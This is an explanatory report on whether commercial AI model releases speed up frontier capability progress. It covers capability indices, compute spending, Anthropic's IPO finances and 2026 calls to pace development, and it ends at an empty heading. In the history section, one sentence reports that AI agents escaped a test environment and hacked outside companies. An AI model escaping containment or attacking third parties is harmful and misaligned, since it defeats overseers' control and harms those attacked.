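# Whether commercial AI product releases accelerate frontier capability progress

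## Releases, frontiers and how the question arose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and a few other companies build large AI models and sell access to them or publish them. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached so far on a stated measure. People inside and outside these companies disagree about whether putting a strong model on the market leads to a more capable one sooner. Those who worry about this mostly think that researchers need time to make powerful AI safe and may not have much of it.

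### From training to general release

A language model gets its basic abilities from pretraining, the first stage of its development. The developer feeds a very large neural network a huge body of text and code, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of the data. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, although developers have relied more on the stage after it since 2024.

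The next stage, post-training, turns the raw predictor into something a customer can use. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever tended to produce success. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. Developers used reinforcement learning more heavily with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

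A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a finished model. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before the public gets them. This use includes writing code and running experiments for later models. There are therefore two frontiers: the public frontier, the best that outsiders can use, and the internal frontier, which also includes unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent speed-up in AI progress shows only when one counts the internal models.

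In this report, releasing a model means making it available outside the company that developed it. In a limited release, only chosen customers get access, for example because the developer thinks the model's hacking abilities are too dangerous to sell to everyone. In a general release, anyone can buy access. Some developers go further and publish the weights, after which anyone with enough hardware can run the model and the developer cannot take it back. Developers also train many models that they never release.

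### Compute

In AI, "compute" means computing work and, loosely, the specialised chips that do it. A developer needs compute for training runs, experiments and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. All three draw on the same stock of chips, so a chip answering a customer's question cannot run an experiment at the same time.

The final training runs behind released models account for a minority of AI developers' spending on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to these runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, machine-generated training data and basic research. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts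 when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Three companies are a small sample, and each estimate is very uncertain, but most of the money went toward finding out what works both at a company spending $141 million and at one spending $5 billion.

Serving customers can cost about two-thirds as much as training. Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, inferred that the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, went on inference. Training cost $4.1 billion in the same year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

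Chips are also scarce. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to serve tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. When chips are scarce, a popular product ties up some that researchers could have used, but it also brings in money for more.

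The first of these effects is strong enough that some people want to use it to slow capability progress. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, proposes that the US government make companies use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, to serve outside customers, which would leave less for research. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data, because otherwise serving customers could itself help train the next model.

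### Two yardsticks

A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of test problems. It stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. To get around this, Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the models that took several benchmarks to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty, and a model gets a higher ECI for doing well on harder ones.

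The statistics come from the theory of school examinations. For a sister index on mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If $a$ is 0.2, for example, a model ten points above that difficulty should score about 88%. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI concedes that an ECI value on its own is an abstract number. It sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130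 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) among released models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, one point takes a little under four weeks. Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that set the record of 162.5 in June 2026, has a 90% confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months of progress at that rate. The index is therefore good for following a trend over a year or two but poor for determining who was ahead in a given month. It cannot reliably rank Claude 3 Opus (126.5) against the original GPT-4 (126.2), although they were released almost a year apart.

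The other yardstick comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do well over a hundred self-contained tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some it has to rely on expert estimates.
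2. It connects the model to software tools and runs it six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and an employee who already knows the project would often be quicker.

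When METR introduced the measure, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the horizons of several well-known models, which can stand beside Epoch AI's scores:

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
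|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |

The last horizon is very uncertain. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and few remained that could set an upper bound. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

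Both measures are weighted towards work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI tested four measures and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the ECI, the time horizon and its mathematics index. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, the areas developers have targeted with reinforcement learning. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had little data from before the reasoning models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests.

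The change of pace in these measures coincides with a new way of training models, so it is not by itself evidence that selling the models sped up progress.

### The disagreement

One side holds that every strong product shortens the time left to make AI safe. On this view, investors see that there is money to be made, competitors see what they have to beat, and the added capital and companies bring the next level of capability sooner. The part about capital is plausible on its face. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), growth in compute has driven much of AI progress so far, and the largest developers now plan data centres that cost far more than their profits could cover. They need outside funding, and a product that sells strengthens their case to investors.

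The other side replies that another developer would have released a similar product within weeks. If so, a developer that holds back gives up revenue and influence but barely delays progress. Some examples in Epoch AI's table seem to fit this argument. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Thirty days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1, less than 1.5 points below Fable 5 and well within the margin of error.

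But release dates like these cannot settle the question, because they would look the same whether OpenAI already had its model nearly ready or worked faster because Anthropic was ahead. The two claims could also both be true: that a rival would have matched any single release within weeks, and that the whole practice of selling frontier models has brought the frontier forward by years. Someone deciding whether to launch one product next month needs the first estimate, while a government considering rules for the industry needs the second.

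### From ChatGPT to the calls for a slower pace

The argument became public in stages. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and rivals hurried to respond. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, critics accused it of breaking what they had understood as an assurance not to push the frontier forward. In 2026 the developers themselves began to discuss slowing down. On 4 June Anthropic called for a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). Within days OpenAI called for an international body that could slow frontier development when needed (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that act through software over many steps, had escaped a test environment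 and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). An open letter from employees followed a week later. On 12 September the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

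The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gave the debate its current vocabulary. An early version had signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need to buy time, but each company and country faces heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technology and the forms of oversight that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

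The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for preparation. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the signatories did not call for a change of speed now, and thinks this restraint is why so many could sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose response Mowshowitz reprints, thought it understated the danger. By Andrew Trask's count, which relies on LinkedIn for staff numbers, the signatories made up about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind, though senior people signed at a higher rate.

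Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier capabilities improve, without stopping. AI Futures Project, however, defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction, and lists a temporary pause as one way to do it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a distinction that matters more for the question of releases. If developers keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer safety tests, it counts this as a release delay rather than pacing, because capabilities continue to grow inside the companies.

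## The difference between advancing the frontier and speeding it up

A release advances the frontier if it raises the best level available on a stated measure. It accelerates progress if some later capability arrives sooner than it would have without the release. People often use the two phrases for the same complaint, but the claims require different evidence. Scores and release dates are enough to show an advance. Showing acceleration also requires knowing what would have happened without the release.

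### Acceleration as a difference of dates

Take a stated capability $c$, such as a score on an index. The acceleration that a release causes is

$$A(c) = T_{\text{no release}}(c) - T_{\text{release}}(c)$$

where each $T$ is the date on which some model first reaches $c$. If a system that would have appeared in February appears in January because of the release, the acceleration is one month. It is negative if a popular product takes more compute away from research than its revenue pays for.

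The capability has to be above the level of the released model itself. Otherwise every advance of the public frontier would count as acceleration, because customers get the new level sooner than the next developer would have provided it. Suppose a company releases a model scoring 150 in January, a rival was going to release its own 150 in March, and a model scoring 152 comes out in June with or without the January release. The January release advances the frontier and gives customers level 150 two months earlier, but $A(152)$ is zero because level 152 arrives no sooner.

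The answer can also vary with the capability one picks. A release might bring the whole later schedule forward by three weeks, in which case $A$ is three weeks at every level. Or it might raise the growth rate from $r$ to $r'$ points a year, and then the gain builds up:

$$A(c) = (c - c_0)\left(\frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{r'}\right)$$

$c_0$ is the level at which the growth rate changes. If growth rises from 15 to 16.5 points a year, a capability 15 points above $c_0$ arrives about five weeks early, and one 45 points above it arrives about 14 weeks early. If rivals would have caught up anyway, $A$ shrinks towards zero at higher levels. Epoch AI uses "acceleration" to mean a rise in the growth rate, so its finding that progress sped up in 2024 describes the slope of a trend, not the effect of any release.

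"No release" needs defining too. The developer might keep the model for its own research, sell it three months later, or never have trained it, and each alternative gives a different date. An expected release can also speed up work before it happens. If OpenAI hurries because it expects a launch from Anthropic, Anthropic could not undo that speed-up by cancelling on launch day.

### Which frontier moves

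A release directly advances only the public frontier, because the internal frontier advanced earlier, when the developer finished the model. If a developer sells an intermediate version first, the public frontier rises in two steps instead of one, and outsiders see more frequent progress even though the research is no faster. Epoch AI checked whether this affected its trend estimates by drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models, so that more frequent releases would not count as faster progress, and its main conclusions held. Leaving out internal models can still distort estimates of progress. According to Globaia, METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic in October 2026 is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

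Limited releases fall in between, because they advance the public frontier for only a few customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone with a paid subscription can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedicine have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

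A model can also move the frontier at a given price. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that the average task cost $7.63 with Fable 5.1 and $3.26 with Astra. For both models, the list prices for ordinary input and output were $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra was cheaper mainly because it wrote fewer tokens.

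Cost comparisons depend heavily on how long the developer or tester lets each model work. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting and its own model at "xhigh", and that Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. The setting can also determine which model leads. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* shows Fable 5.2 ahead on the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort, but the leading models all tied at 62 at xhigh.

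Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones, have their own frontier, and so does each field of work. When Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out, it led GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, with 69.9%. Gemini 4 Carbon led on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, with 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%. Anthropic and Google could therefore each claim the frontier by citing a different test. A general index hides such differences, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) even if it is very capable in its own field.

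### Claude 3 Opus against GPT-4

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, shows how small and hard to measure an advance can be. In the edition of the index with data to June 2026, Epoch AI scores the model at 126.9 and the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8. The lead is 1.04 points before rounding.

To turn this into time, divide by the rate at which the frontier was rising. Epoch AI estimated that rate from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record, fitted two connected straight lines through them, and tried 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit puts the bend at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, an increase of about 85%. At the later rate Claude 3 Opus's lead is worth 3.5 weeks of progress:

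$$\frac{1.04}{15.5} \times 52 \approx 3.5$$

At the earlier rate, the lead is worth 6.5 weeks, so it comes to about four to seven weeks. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the rates are 6 to 11 points a year before progress sped up and 13 to 18 after. Using the extremes of those intervals widens the range to three to nine weeks.

The scores are a larger source of doubt. Epoch AI refits the index as it adds data, and the gap between these two old models has changed across editions. The gap also depends on the version of GPT-4, because OpenAI's June 2023 update scores four points lower than the original.

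| Comparison with Claude 3 Opus | Lead in points | Weeks at 15.5 a year | Weeks at 8.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4, data to June 2026 | 1.04 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Original GPT-4, data to December 2025 | 0.77 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Original GPT-4, edition with scores of 126.5 and 126.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, data to June 2026 | 5.13 | 17 | 32 |

Even within one edition of the index, the uncertainty is much larger than Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4. With data to June 2026, the interval for Claude 3 Opus runs from 124.5 to 131.9, and GPT-4's from 121.4 to 133.4. Under the crude assumption that the two errors are independent and normally distributed, Claude 3 Opus has only about a 60% chance of being the stronger model. Separate intervals are poorly suited to comparing models, since some of the error may affect both alike. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced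 a new statistical method for the index, partly so that people could compare models directly.

The original GPT-4 was also a year old by then, and OpenAI had released a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023. Epoch AI's table has no score for that version, but METR's original time-horizon figures include it. The time horizons are 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 6.4 for Claude 3 Opus and 8.6 for the November GPT-4 Turbo. On that measure, Claude 3 Opus beat the original GPT-4 but did not advance the frontier, although these intervals overlap heavily too. OpenAI released another GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April 2024, which scores 127.6 on the ECI, slightly above Claude 3 Opus.

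One objection to the conversion comes from *General capability*, an online essay on measuring AI, which compares the ECI to IQ: modelling assumptions fix the size of a point, so a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100. This is a good reason not to read much into a lead expressed in points. It matters less for a lead expressed in weeks, because stretching the scale around 126 would stretch the lead and the growth rate there equally, leaving their ratio unchanged. But this argument relies on the growth rate near 126, and Epoch AI's rates are averages over about two years each, during which the frontier rose unevenly and stood still for most of a year after GPT-4.

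Stretching the scale also doesn't correct for the choice of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in the week after GPT-6 Astra came out. TRT Haber reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 before the revisions and by 57 to 55 after the first, which removed a benchmark that models had nearly solved and added new ones. After the second, the two tied at 53. The choice of models to compare matters too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but roughly on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale.

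The choice of edition matters for newer models too. Claude Fable 5's June 2026 record disappears in the edition with data through that month. In that edition, Epoch AI scores it at 161.0, just below the 161.3 of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April.

### What "meaningfully" could mean

Some of the critics in March 2024 had understood Anthropic to say that it would not *meaningfully* advance the frontier. The word could mean at least three things, and whether Claude 3 Opus meaningfully advanced the frontier depends on which one is used.

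Advancing the frontier could mean making a gain clearly larger than measurement error. Claude 3 Opus's lead over the original GPT-4 was not that large, and neither were most later leads. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, with a median stay of about seven weeks. At the later growth rate, seven weeks of progress amounts to about two points, well within the error on a single model. A threshold for single releases therefore misses progress made in small steps. A developer could stay below it with every launch while the industry as a whole climbed more than 30 points, as it did between early 2024 and June 2026.

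"Meaningfully" could also mean ahead of the trend. At 8.3 points a year, the frontier would have gained about eight points in the year after GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus added one, so by this standard it clearly did not meaningfully advance the frontier. The drawback is that as the industry speeds up, a launch can add more points without counting as a meaningful advance. A launch that would have been far ahead of trend in 2023 is ordinary at 15 points a year.

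The meaning of "advancing the frontier" that best fits the safety worry is making later, more dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. That is acceleration, and benchmark results on launch day can't show it. Epoch AI's best estimate of when the pace of progress changed is five weeks after Claude 3 Opus came out. This is little evidence that the release caused the change, because reasoning models arrived the same year and the estimate's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

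### Releases that fit one definition and not the other

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the obvious candidate for a release that sped up the frontier without advancing it much. It was built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which Epoch AI dates to March of that year and gives an ECI score of 118.6. Google's PaLM, an unreleased model dated to April, scored 114.6. Both scores have intervals nearly 20 points wide, so the index cannot reliably separate the two. ChatGPT made the capability far easier to use by letting anyone type into a free web page, but neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon measures ease of use.

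Even here, the acceleration depends on which capability level one picks. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT. Developers need months to train such a model, so ChatGPT can hardly have made GPT-4's level of capability arrive much sooner. Any large effect would have to be at higher levels, in models that developers started or enlarged in response to ChatGPT. If that happened, ChatGPT accelerated progress even though it barely moved the public frontier itself.

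A cheaper model of about equal strength can speed up progress without advancing the frontier. According to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost per task. Sol does not raise the best score, but a research team that relies on a model for its code can run roughly five times as many such tasks on the same budget. The effect on the whole field depends on where the saving comes from. A model that needs fewer tokens frees chips for other work, while a cut in the seller's profit margin lets customers buy more without increasing the number of chips. OpenAI presumably benefited from Sol before its release, so the release accelerates progress mainly through what other people do with the model.

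Open-weight models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, raise the open-weight frontier, which is behind the public frontier most people have in mind. The earlier Kimi K2.6 advanced only the open-weight frontier when it came out on 20 April 2026. Its ECI score in Epoch AI's table was 151.4, ahead of other open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 149.7. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.4, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.3, three days after Kimi K2.6.

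It could still accelerate both. People who cannot access a closed model's weights can study and retrain an open-weight one, and developers of closed models may respond with their own launches or price cuts. It could also slow the leaders if it takes customers whose payments would have funded their research. The score alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

The opposite case is a release that a rival overtakes almost at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, first for some organisations and within days for paying ChatGPT users, according to its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, judged that Astra clearly beat Fable 5.1 on many metrics, including the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where Astra scored 97.6%. But on benchmarks run under similar conditions,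 Journal du Net found Fable 5.1 still ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by 65.0% to 57.2%, while Astra led on scientific research tasks by 64.6% to 52.6%.

OpenAI cannot have trained Astra in the two days after Fable 5.1 was released, so that release did not contribute to Astra's capabilities. The release brought Astra's level of capability to market at most a few days sooner, and only if OpenAI moved its launch date in response. Fable 5.1 may still have sped up later models by earning money for Anthropic's research or by giving rivals a new target. That effect depends little on how long Fable 5.1 stayed the top model.

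## How product revenue and investment pay for research

The financial argument for acceleration is that product revenue, and the promise of more, attracts investment. The developer spends both on compute and staff, which produce a more capable model sooner. Outsiders have been able to check much of this for one company, Anthropic, since October 2026, when it published its accounts as part of its filing for an initial public offering (IPO). The prospectus, known as an S-1, deserves more trust than earlier press reports because a company is legally liable for false statements in it.

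### What the products earn

AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. In a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher than the revenue in the accounts. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion but booked only $4.59 billion for the year. It had booked $386 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2023, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

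The older run rates come from the press. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) gives the figures for the end of 2024, and Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* cites Reuters for those for spring 2025. Epoch AI collected the next three run rates. The latest Anthropic figures are from its filing, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

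| Date | Anthropic run rate | OpenAI run rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $1bn | $5.5bn | Press reports |
| March 2025 | $2bn | | Press report |
| May 2025 | $3bn | | Press report |
| End of 2025 | about $9bn | | Epoch AI's compilation |
| February 2026 | | over $25bn | Epoch AI's compilation |
| May 2026 | over $47bn | | Epoch AI's compilation |
| September 2026 | $71bn | | Company filing |
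| October 2026 | $81bn | $50bn | Filing for Anthropic, unnamed source for OpenAI |

OpenAI's latest figure is doubtful. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors it had reached $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. But Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in late September, also from unnamed sources. At least one of these figures is wrong, unless they measure different things.

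It is unclear how much this revenue depends on having the newest model on sale. OpenAI reportedly told the same investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular models and competition from Astra. But Astra can explain little of it, because it came out less than four weeks before the third quarter ended.

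Anthropic also grew very fast while holding back its strongest model. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz reprints, Dario Amodei writes that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June. Its revenue run rate rose about fivefold over roughly the same months. Amodei is probably right that selling the model to everyone would have made more money, but older models evidently sold well enough to pay for a great deal of research.

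### Who paid for the research

Revenue used to cover very little of Anthropic's spending. Adding each period's operating loss to its revenue gives its operating costs, and from these one can work out the share that customers paid:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39bn | $2.98bn | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | $8.06bn | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29bn | $0.69bn | 96% |
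| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | $0.57bn | 97% |

Until 2025 investors paid for most of Anthropic's work, and its product mattered mainly because it attracted investment. OpenAI was in a similar position. Its 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion, according to Mediafax, less than the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate it spent on research compute alone. In 2026 Anthropic's customers covered almost all of its costs for the first time.

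The much larger net losses in headlines are a poor guide to spending. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of this mainly to the company's rising valuation. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could swap for shares, and accounting rules treat an increase in the value of those notes as a loss.

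### Capital that followed revenue and capital that came before it

Some investment clearly followed sales. Anthropic set out to raise $5 billion in 2025, when its revenue run rate grew about ninefold. Weber and Renbarger write that investors competed to take part, and by early September the company had raised $13 billion. In May 2026, when its run rate was above $47 billion, it raised another $65 billion.

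The November 2026 share offering was larger still. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 each for 980 million shares, with 956 million sold by the company and the rest by existing holders. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million from the company, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the sale closed on 20 November. Anthropic raised $91.6 billion from these sales before fees. A private sale added about $26 billion, and the planned buyers included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The widely quoted total of $107.3 billion omits the banks' extra shares and includes about $2 billion that went to existing holders.

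Some funding arrived before the revenue needed to repay it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres and chips in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders committed in early 2026, before sales took off. A company set up to finance the chips borrows the money, buys the hardware and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from the hardware, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that guarantee at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion.

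These lenders lent against expected revenue, so a product can bring in capital before it has earned much. It is harder to say how much, if anything, they would have lent to a company with nothing to sell. Anthropic's founders raised hundreds of millions of dollars before they had a product, about a hundredth of the later sums. That comparison exaggerates the product's role, because the models also became far more capable in between and investors became keener on AI in general.

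The big technology companies are spending even more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to figures Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. These companies have large profits from advertising, shopping and software, so they can build capacity before AI products pay for it. Much of that capacity goes to uses other than training frontier models.

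Some of the investment in AI developers is circular. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. In effect, a cloud company can pay for its stake in a developer partly with compute. The arrangement still gives the developer chips it might not otherwise have had, but adding the investment to the cloud company's construction budget would count some of the same money twice.

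### From money to chips and staff

Anthropic has spent little of the capital it raised. Mowshowitz reports that by the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A large funding round is therefore weak evidence that research sped up that year. The reserves probably helped by making suppliers more willing to sign long contracts.

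Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the amended filing of 2 November puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Earlier press totals are lower and not directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters' $518 billion came from an earlier confidential draft, while MarketWatch's $807 billion mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen. The June reserves and the November proceeds together come to about 28% of the $895.4 billion, so Anthropic is relying on customers for most of the rest.

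AI companies need time to turn new revenue or investment into compute. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The money from a successful product launched in June may therefore add few chips before the following summer, and any resulting acceleration would mainly affect models trained after that.

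A developer can rent chips at short notice for a much higher price. Anthropic spent $5 billion on such short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. This was a main reason its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter and about $1.70 in the third.

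When no spare chips exist, higher spending by one developer mostly shifts chips from other developers. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia capacity from SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models and could have used some of those chips itself. The deal helps Anthropic's research, but it helps the field as a whole only if Anthropic uses the chips better or if the payments lead someone to build more. The same applies to staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, roughly 170% more than a year earlier, but a researcher who moves there from another frontier developer does not increase the number of researchers in the field.

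Money and chips don't guarantee a training run. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. An extra billion dollars speeds up research less at a company held back by security or a lack of good ideas than at one that is only short of compute.

### Share prices around model releases

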